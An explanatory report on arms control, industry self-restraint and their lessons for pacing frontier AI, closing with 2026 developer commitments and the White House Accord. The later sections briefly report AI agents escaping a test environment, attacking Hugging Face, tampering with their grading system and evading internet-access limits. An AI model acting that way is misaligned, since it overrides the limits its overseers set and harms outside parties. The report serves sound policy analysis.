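All four bilateral treaties have ended, while four of the six treaties with more parties are still in force. This probably reflects the treaties' content as much as the number of parties. Three of the four bilateral treaties set numerical limits for two rivals, and such limits can become outdated or stop suiting one side. The surviving treaties mostly ban a weapon or an activity. A treaty can also remain in force while a member is breaking it.

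### What systematic studies find

Most researchers' explanations of what predicts arms control concern information and hostility between states. Coe and Vaynman's explanation, the conflict between transparency and security described in the previous section, fits both the naval treaties and the INF talks. They also found this conflict in arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The conflict is therefore a common obstacle, although they examined three settings of their choosing, not every failed negotiation.

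In her book, Vaynman adds that political change can create openings for formal agreements. A government does not bother with an agreement if it is nearly certain that a rival would cheat, and an informal understanding may be enough if it is nearly certain that the rival would comply. A formal agreement becomes more attractive when the government is less sure, and a change in the rival's domestic politics can make it less sure.

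To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose an agreement is worth 5 to a state if its rival complies and −4 if the rival cheats. Intrusive monitoring subtracts 0.5, including the harm from revealing secrets, but gives enough warning to reduce the damage from cheating from 4 to 1.

| Chance that the rival would cheat | Agreement without monitoring | Agreement with intrusive monitoring |
|---|---|---|
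| 10% | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| 60% | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| 90% | −3.1 | −0.9 |

A state that sees a 90% chance that its rival will cheat refuses any agreement. If unexpected political changes lower its estimate to 60%, it still thinks the rival will probably cheat, but a closely monitored agreement becomes worth trying. Vaynman applies this argument to the INF Treaty. American officials were unsure whether the new Soviet leaders really wanted to cooperate, while Gorbachev's advisers were studying how the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican losses of 1986 had affected Reagan. Direct evidence of what Soviet leaders concluded is scarce, so part of this account is inference.

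*Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* compares 22 agreements since the First World War to find which combinations of conditions lead to success or failure. Agreements between rival great powers were more likely to fail if they limited each country's total forces or if they delegated no authority to an outside body. The proposed explanation for the effect of force limits is that the balance between rivals shifts even when everyone complies, as it did under the CFE Treaty. But the comparison uses four yes-or-no conditions, which have 16 possible combinations. That leaves fewer than one and a half agreements per combination, so classifying a few of them differently as successes or failures could change the results.

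Nelson studied 43 negotiations and agreements from 1945 to 2010, including failed ones. She found that modest agreements are easier to reach but less durable than those with a wide range of terms, including measures to build confidence. Existing trust may explain part of the difference in durability, because states that already trust each other may accept more terms. Her main example of a durable agreement was the CFE Treaty. She wrote in 2013 that its intrusive measures had helped it survive great political changes, but it lasted only ten more years.

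*New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control*, from the Peace Research Center Prague, describes a quantitative analysis by Tobias Risse. He argues that rivalry with a major power makes a smaller state less supportive of arms control, because major powers can shape negotiations so that the limits fall mainly on their rivals. Rivalry between two major powers has no substantial effect on their support, because it increases both the drawbacks and the benefits of an agreement.

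The prospects for arms control also depend on the technology. A comparison of 24 weapon technologies sorts them by how easily observers can distinguish military from civilian uses and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. The second property determines how many other secrets an inspection might expose.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects: long-range missiles after 1970 | Possible with limited inspections: warships, tanks |
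| **Hard to distinguish** | Possible with intrusive inspections: nuclear technology | Worst prospects: cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970 |

Of the five technologies in the worst group for arms control, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which nobody could verify. Negotiations over anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it, and inspectors who examined one closely enough to tell whether it was a weapon would have learned much about other military systems.

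### Does the record favour two powers?

The strongest evidence that bipolarity helps arms control is that the two superpowers repeatedly limited the weapons they feared most. But modern history has had only one period with two clearly dominant powers. The same two states negotiated SALT, the INF Treaty and START, drawing on the same experience, so these agreements are closer to one long case than to three independent ones. New START came after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the world was no longer bipolar in the usual sense.

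Bipolarity also coincided with nuclear weapons and satellites. Nuclear weapons gave both sides a strong reason to avoid war, and satellites let them check compliance with limits without entering each other's territory. The naval powers of the 1920s had neither, yet five of them kept an agreement for more than a decade, and they might have achieved more with satellites.

Comparing different weapons in the same period holds the number of powers constant. In the 1920s the same powers reached an agreement on battleships but not on aircraft. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a second SALT agreement on missiles, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making little progress. The number of powers therefore cannot explain these differences. They suggest that the subject of an agreement matters a great deal, but they cannot show how much the number of powers matters.

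Treaties are also a biased sample, because governments choose whom to include and what to discuss. SALT excluded Britain, France and China, whose arsenals were small enough to ignore, and the test ban excluded the underground tests that had blocked agreement for five years. Looking only at finished treaties therefore makes every arrangement seem easier than it was, and the number of signatories may reflect what the negotiators thought they could achieve.

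The number of signatories is a poor guide to polarity. The NPT has about 190 members, but the United States and the Soviet Union jointly led the committee that negotiated it and presented identical drafts in 1967. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their dominance, because both feared that the end of bipolarity would make war between them more likely. If he is right, some agreements were attempts to prevent the rise of a third power as well as a result of there being two.

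Domestic politics can also defeat an agreement between two powers. The United States never ratified the second SALT agreement, although both countries largely observed it for several years. The record shows that two powers can agree if they are roughly equal and can see what they are limiting. It leaves open whether three or five could do so under the same conditions, and the failures of 1946 and 1964 show that having only two sides is not enough.

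### What carries over to AI

Arms control is easier when weapons are visible and slow to build, and this lesson probably carries over best to AI. A large data centre, like a battleship, takes a long time to build and is hard to hide. A limit on large concentrations of compute would therefore have better prospects than a limit on what software can do, which has more in common with the failed talks on anti-satellite weapons.

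The comparison of 24 technologies led to a pessimistic forecast for AI, because its military and civilian uses will be hard to tell apart and it will be part of almost everything. This is a serious objection to an agreement on military AI. But a safety agreement could limit all very large training runs, regardless of who conducts them or why, so inspectors would not need to separate military runs from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1920s, when the powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military. Such a ban would have been much easier to check but would have done too much harm to the civilian economy. A broad limit on AI would likewise block valuable civilian work. An agreement could restrict harmful conduct instead of the technology, but then others could respond only after the damage was done.

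Competition would also probably move to whatever an agreement leaves unrestricted, as it did from battleships to cruisers and from launchers to warheads. If developers could not use more compute for training, they would put more effort into better training methods, or into running existing models for longer on each problem. A cap on training compute could still slow progress, but by less than the reduction in compute suggests.

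Nuclear arms control could tolerate small violations that AI agreements might not. If Russia had secretly kept 50 extra warheads under New START, it would have exceeded the limit by about 3%, and the United States could still have retaliated. The same 50 warheads would matter far more under a ban on all nuclear weapons. An AI agreement is like the ban if one hidden project could achieve a decisive breakthrough, and like New START if a small lead brings only a small advantage.

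Governments own their missiles and warships, but private companies build most frontier AI. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. He draws on the Cold War to argue for AI arms control between the two states, and expects that less competition between them would also ease the pressure on American companies. That seems plausible to the extent that companies justify their speed by pointing to China. But they would still compete for customers and investment unless each government applied the same limits to all its companies. The agreement would then have two sides with many members, like the CFE Treaty, except that the members would be companies and each government could compel its own to comply.

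A two-tier agreement like the NPT might suit a world with two leading AI states and many followers. The leaders could accept limits on their largest projects and offer the others a bargain like the one Stafford and Trager modelled. But countries with their own AI ambitions may see this as an attempt to keep them behind. A state can also cross a software threshold more cheaply than a nuclear one, especially if developers publish capable models.

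Arms control has usually moved more slowly than AI. If AI compute keeps doubling every nine months, it will grow tenfold during talks as long as those for SALT. A limit negotiators set at the start could be badly outdated by the time anyone signs it. An AI agreement would therefore need a quick way to change its limits, like the Montreal Protocol's, which lets members tighten controls on ozone-depleting chemicals without negotiating a new treaty.

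## Restraint organised by industries

Like governments, companies in several industries have accepted limits on dangerous or profitable conduct, with uneven success. Some groups of more than 50 companies kept their agreements, while some groups of three or four repeatedly failed. Success depended less on the number of companies than on what each could lose from another's mistake and who could punish a breach.

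### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Jimmy Carter appointed a panel to investigate, and on its recommendation the industry formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). More than 50 electricity companies owned reactors or were building them, and all joined.

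The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends experienced operators, many from other companies, to inspect each US nuclear plant about every two years. They write a confidential report and grade the plant, and chief executives hear at an annual meeting how their plants compare. A presentation at CSIS, a Washington research institute, lists chief executives' involvement among the main reasons for INPO's success.

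The companies accepted inspection because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. If 50 companies are equally likely to cause an accident, 98% of the risk to each comes from the other 49, compared with half when there are only two companies. A larger group therefore has more reason to inspect its members, although each company might still hope to leave the effort to others.

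Insurance made it harder for plants to stay out of INPO. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all American reactors share the excess, up to a fixed amount per reactor. That amount was $5 million in 1979 and is now about $166 million, which comes to roughly $16 billion across some 95 reactors. Devanney, a blogger who favours nuclear power, says this arrangement led to INPO's creation. He also says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. This second point seems stronger, because a plant could not operate without insurance, whereas $5 million was little compared with the cost of a reactor. The companies' own mutual insurer also considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, so poor safety costs money even without an accident.

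The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, could close a plant. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) twice showed the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one case. Peer pressure could fail without the regulator's support. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect, before the NRC closed it in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty.

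Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident. Most of the companies were also regulated monopolies in separate territories, so, unlike AI developers, they could teach each other safer methods without losing customers. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling in 2010, its co-chairman William Reilly wanted it only in addition to strong federal regulation.

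### Chemicals and Responsible Care

The chemical industry had a similar reason to act. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes mainly in industries the public distrusts. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made such a code, Responsible Care, a condition of membership.

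The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but King and Lenox found that it had never done so.

To see whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used the US government's register of toxic emissions for 1987 to 1996, which gave them data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

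Members started out dirtier than comparable companies and then improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. That is a weak test, because it uses only companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly. The safest conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement.

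The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, still fell by nearly half. Improvement sped up after 1990 among non-members but not among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes three problems with such programmes. Companies with poor records may join to improve their image (adverse selection), members may make less effort after joining (moral hazard), and outsiders benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. Cunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994), an Australian study of Responsible Care, also found collective-action problems.

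Responsible Care had about three times as many members as INPO, which may have made it harder to manage. But its members also had no common insurer and no regulator that acted on the association's findings. Antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on each other, so a trade association may be unable to punish its members. In the 2000s the association began to require certification by outside auditors.

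### Ozone and the producers of CFCs

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Thousands of companies used CFCs, but few made them. The United States had five producers, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply.

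DuPont resisted regulation of CFCs for years and largely stopped its research on substitutes around 1981, when new limits looked unlikely. In 1986 it changed course and supported an international limit. It expected substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation made them profitable. American producers also feared that their own government would restrict them while European rivals carried on, so an international rule suited them better than a national one.

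The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The following March, after a scientific panel confirmed damage to the ozone layer, DuPont announced that it would stop making them. Governments later tightened the treaty, and industrial countries ended nearly all production by 1996.

DuPont gave up relatively little when it stopped making CFCs, which brought in about 2% of its revenue. It could also sell more expensive substitutes that fewer competitors knew how to make. AI developers have no comparable substitute. A company that stops making more capable models gives up its main product, unless customers will pay for safer models.

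The treaty also made it costly to stay outside. It could take effect only once at least 11 states, together accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals, had ratified it. Members then had to stop importing CFCs from non-members and, later, exporting CFCs to them.

The earlier example of ten developers shows how such measures can change the outcome. Each developer that slowed down gave everyone a benefit of 1 but lost 2.5 itself, and the coalition stopped growing at three. Suppose that members also refuse to trade with outsiders, and that each refusal reduces an outsider's payoff by 0.6. With three members, an outsider gets 3 − 1.8 = 1.2 by staying out and 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 by joining, so it joins. The gain from joining grows with each new member, so all ten eventually join.

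If each member's refusal to trade lowers an outsider's payoff by only 0.4, a coalition of three does not grow, because a fourth developer would get 1.8 by staying out and 1.5 by joining. But a coalition that starts with five keeps its members and attracts the rest. A minimum membership, like the one in the Montreal Protocol, can therefore make weak trade measures effective. The example leaves out what members lose by giving up trade, which would be considerable if a large producer stayed outside.

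Developing countries needed incentives as well as a threat. They used few CFCs but expected to need many more refrigerators. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the industrial countries agreed to pay for the developing countries' transition through a fund that started with $160 million for three years, or up to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member state eventually ratified the treaty.

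In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2013. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where small factories had used it to make foam. Emissions fell again after the authorities intervened. Sensors could pick up the gas without anyone entering a factory, but it took about five years to discover the breach. The large producers had long since stopped, and the violators were small companies using an old, simple technology. An AI agreement could have the same problem once the methods for building a dangerous model are cheap and widely known.

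### DNA synthesis and the companies outside the consortium

Laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialised companies, which could unknowingly supply part of a dangerous virus. In 2006 a Guardian reporter had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). Five German companies formed an association in 2007 and drafted a code under which experts checked orders by hand. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* notes that checking by hand was expensive, particularly as the price of DNA was falling.

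In 2009 five leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed to screen both orders and customers. Their founding announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, put their share of the world's gene synthesis capacity at about 80%. By 2026 the consortium had 36 members and still held about 80% of the market, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. The figures are slightly different measures, one of capacity and the other of market share, and the first is the companies' own estimate. If both are roughly right, business outside the consortium has grown about as fast as business inside it.

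Consortium members get some benefits that outsiders do not. *Screening State of Play*, a survey of providers, mentions a shared database of dangerous sequences and a system for reporting suspicious orders. A member must demonstrate its screening when it joins, but EBRC found no requirement for later tests. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a company that screens its orders, calls the consortium "largely an honor system" and warns that a provider that skips screening may win the order.

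Yassif infers from the consortium's market share that about one in five orders goes unscreened. The estimate is rough because some companies outside the consortium also screen, and a company's share of sales may differ from its share of orders. Market share also matters less if a criminal can choose the supplier. Suppose eight of ten equally large providers screen perfectly and two do not screen at all. A criminal who picks a provider at random avoids screening 20% of the time, but one who knows which two don't screen can always avoid it.

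Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want to keep criminals uncertain about which providers would fill their orders. They aim for more than 80% of companies to screen orders and customers by 2030. This is more demanding than covering 80% of the market, because a small provider counts as much as a large one.

DNA suppliers that screen orders have asked governments to require their competitors to do the same. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a White House policy, issued in November 2026, that partly does this. From October 2027, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. The government will test suppliers' screening, and buyers who break the rule can lose federal funding for up to five years. Suppliers that serve only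 private customers stay outside the system, although bills in Congress would cover them too.

*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* warns that a law in one country can drive customers to cheaper providers abroad. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects that the United States could limit this problem by making screening a condition of access to its market. Foreign companies would then have a commercial reason to comply, even without a treaty.

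### What makes cartels last

Economists have also studied hundreds of real cartels, groups of companies that agree to keep prices high. In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed this research and found that cartels last about five years on average, but many collapse within a year and some survive for decades.

Collusion became rare in laboratory experiments with more than two firms, but real cartels show no such clear pattern. Richard Posner's 1970 study of American cases found that 52% of 79 cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of 28 larger ones. With so few large cartels, chance could easily produce that difference. Andrew Dick found that legal American export cartels lasted longer when they had more members, and the effect was statistically significant. Some other researchers found that cartels lasted longer in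 concentrated industries, while others found that concentration made no significant difference.

Nineteenth-century American railways are an example of how weak the link between the number of companies and the length of their cooperation can be. Three or four companies in the Midwest repeatedly agreed on prices, but each agreement broke down, usually after two to five years. About 15 companies in the South cooperated for three times as long on average, possibly because their lines were less connected, so they competed less directly.

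Larger cartels often had help from outside organisations. Connor (2011) found that cartels supported by a third party had 15.5 members on average, compared with 4.7 for those without known support. Levenstein and Suslow report that trade associations or governments played a key role in every modern international cartel with more than about six members. These bodies can collect members' sales figures and notice when a member breaks the agreement.

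The data also have serious biases. Prosecutors may be more likely to catch large cartels, and two or three companies may keep prices high without an explicit agreement that would appear in the records. A successful cartel can also increase the number of companies, because high prices keep weak ones in business. Given these biases, it is unsafe to conclude that more members help, and the data cannot rule out some advantage for small groups.

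The findings on market share are more consistent. Three of the studies in the review found that cartels that controlled more of the market lasted longer. New competitors and disputes over terms were the most common causes of failure, ahead of cheating. Successful cartels generally relied on regular reports or joint sales offices to prevent cheating, because a price war hurts every member. Some producers also seem to have learned from experience. The copper producers' five cartels lasted 2, 4, 6, 4 and 19 years.

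Government policy can outweigh these factors. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) reports that cartels became significantly more likely to end after 1995, when competition authorities stepped up enforcement. AI companies that agree to slow down could face the same enforcement, since a pact to delay products may look like a cartel even if its purpose is safety.

### Liability, enforcement and exclusion

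| Case | Companies | Harm from another's failure | Outside enforcer | Cost of staying outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Over 50, all inside | Large, through public opinion and insurance | Regulator able to close plants | Almost no access to insurance |
| Responsible Care, 1990s | 130–160 of about 1,500 | Damage to reputation | None for the code | Small |
| CFC phase-out | Few producers, many users | Environmental damage | National governments | Loss of trade |
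| DNA screening | 36 members, others outside | Possible pandemic, stricter rules | Federal policy from 2027, only for publicly funded buyers | Small so far |

Restraint was strongest in nuclear power and ozone, where there was an outside enforcer and companies stood to lose a lot by not taking part. Nuclear power involved dozens of companies, and ozone involved a few large producers. Chemical companies also suffered from each other's accidents but achieved less, so shared harm was not enough on its own. Four cases are too few to separate these causes reliably, and companies may have accepted strict enforcement because they already expected to benefit from it.

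The price-fixing model helps explain why the number of companies can matter less when there is an enforcer. A company that cheats gains the whole monthly profit *M* instead of its share *M*/*n*. Even if it ignores future profits, it will keep the agreement when the expected penalty is at least *M*(1 − 1/*n*). That is 0.5*M* for two companies, 0.9*M* for ten and 0.99*M* for 100. If the enforcer catches half of all breaches, the penalty has to be twice as large, but the penalty required for 100 companies is still less than double that for two. Enforcement offsets less of the effect of numbers if breaches are harder to detect in a larger group. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty for 100 companies would have to be 9.9*M*.

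Frontier AI has few leading companies, but they compete much more directly than the nuclear operators did. Like chemical companies, they also suffer when another company's accident damages public trust. A government could add the missing enforcement by requiring joint insurance or by making access to chips depend on compliance. Cutting off chips would work much like the CFC trade bans, but only while chip-making countries cooperate and outsiders cannot get chips elsewhere.

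## What AI developers and governments have agreed so far

None of the agreements among AI developers has an outside enforcer like the regulator behind INPO or the governments behind the Montreal Protocol. The earliest was the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members share safety research and information about threats, but the forum does not limit what they may build.

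At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a much stronger promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The signatories included companies from the Middle East, South Korea and Europe, as well as the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, whose open-weight model later produced the Firefox attacks. But each company set its own thresholds and judged its own compliance, and several had not published any by the deadline in February 2025.

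### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Developers also publish their own safety policies, some of which depend on what competitors do. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not add much risk.

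One careless rival is enough to trigger this provision. If each rival had an independent 10% chance of releasing such a system in a given year, the chance that at least one of five rivals did so would be 41%.

Anthropic's policy used to commit the company to pausing if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. From October 2024, an exception let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without adequate protection. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge, so Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can take only as much care as its lead allows. The best model typically leads for about seven weeks, so Anthropic will seldom have a large lead, and each new developer at the frontier makes a large lead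 less likely.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic thought a credible pause would need several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. The labs would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

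Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, the least cautious developer has a great deal of influence. It can give OpenAI a reason to weaken its safeguards, and it can prevent Anthropic's conditional pause from starting. Even two cautious companies that had made the same conditional promise as Anthropic might keep racing, because each would be waiting for the other to stop.

### The call to pace the frontier

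In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause. They argued mainly that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

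Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind. They did not commit their employers to anything, and they disagreed considerably in their published comments. John Schulman of the AI developer Thinking Machines wanted the labs to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

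The same month, OpenAI lost control of about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) during a cybersecurity test. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the agents escaped their closed test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They also tried to tamper with the system grading them.

OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training for two weeks. It announced the pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Neither company made its pause conditional on the other's. Each was responding to its own failures and decided for itself when to resume.

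On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress across the industry. He was worried about the Hugging Face attack and about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI. His plan has three steps, each of which needs a larger group than the one before:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
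- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, supported Amodei the same day, and Hassabis soon did too. Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators, the only part of the plan that a second company could adopt immediately, because it did not require agreement on a common limit. Miller (2026) notes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the three men endorsed "variations" of the proposal, so they did not necessarily agree to the same terms. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary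 and pointing out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns on its own.

Amodei could count on some support from his closest commercial rivals, but not from the United States or China, whose cooperation he needed for a global agreement. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

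### The White House Accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of the one-page document. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. An internal team must check that this monitoring works, and an external auditor must assess it independently. A committee of independent board members receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly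 to improve their standards, and accepted that governments might later turn these steps into law.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court and it contains no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore comply while checking different things to different standards.

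The accord covers some of what Amodei had asked for, since external auditors may do part of the work he proposed for embedded evaluators. But it does not limit how fast a company may develop AI, as his plan was meant to do. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan also expects that the accord will not slow the race.

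Each company's duties under the accord apply whether or not the others comply. The accord is therefore less likely to collapse after one breach than an agreement under which any breach permanently ends cooperation. However, the companies also have no agreed way to respond to a breach. Nvidia's participation could have provided one, since most developers depend on its chips. But the accord does not call for Nvidia to stop supplying companies that break their commitments, and Nvidia would lose sales by doing so.

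Microsoft, Amazon, AMD and Palantir did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and executives from AMD and Palantir attended the meeting. Microsoft and Amazon own much of the compute that other companies rent, so their absence from an agreement on compute would matter more than their absence from this one. No Chinese company signed. Meta and Nvidia publish some open-weight models, but Chinese companies develop most of the strongest ones.

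On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies to discuss how to carry out the accord, and they set deadlines (CNA, 2026). By 31 December the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

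These dates at least make it possible to check whether a company has acted. But an auditor hired on the last permitted day would start 13 weeks after the signing, nearly twice as long as the best AI model typically keeps its lead. The companies also signed through their leaders, and Jensen Huang, who signed for Nvidia, resigned in November. Nvidia was still represented at the December meeting.

It is also unclear how independent the outside checks will be. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That gives Accenture a reason not to upset Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* adds that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access the labs promised, partly because the labs have commercial secrets to protect.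 Both problems could be smaller if the companies jointly paid a body that none of them could dismiss, but the accord lets each company choose its own auditor.

### Slowing down alone

OpenAI had paused again shortly before the accord, after an agent in a September training run got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eight weeks after announcing the pause, and was soon close to the lead again.

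Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted more time to improve the model's security and its *alignment*, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, whereas OpenAI had paused in response to particular incidents. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it becomes better at detecting misuse, but only the training delay counts as pacing.

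Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Epoch AI's index usually rises 14 points a year, so six weeks of progress is worth about 1.6 points. Anthropic's best model had recently scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra, so the company could probably stay ahead despite the delay. A developer in third place would have fallen further behind.

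Anthropic has also introduced a waiting period for recursive self-improvement. It bars any new model that advances the frontier from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants a law that would extend the wait to 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies, and longer if a qualified agency thought it necessary. If a company trained a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would let each model help with research for 88% of the time before its successor arrived. A wait of 60 or 90 days would reduce this to 50% or 25%. Progress would slow less than proportionally, since older models could keep working during the wait.

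The waiting period is one of five principles for legislation in Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The others are risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on models whose capabilities have outpaced their safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He does not think self-regulation is enough, because one company that refuses to comply could endanger the public.

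In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to pause if other frontier developers verifiably did. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. His answer matters to the other companies because they need to work on verification if Anthropic would pause once they did. If Anthropic would refuse anyway, better verification could at most slow development.

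Other developers had not slowed down in the same way. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic announced its delay after these releases, but Hassabis had already supported Amodei's call and Google had already signed the accord. Google broke no promise, because it had never agreed to a slower pace.

Some critics think even the proposed law is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. A ban would avoid having to decide how fast AI development can safely go, but it would need at least as much cooperation from other countries as pacing does.

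### Washington and Beijing

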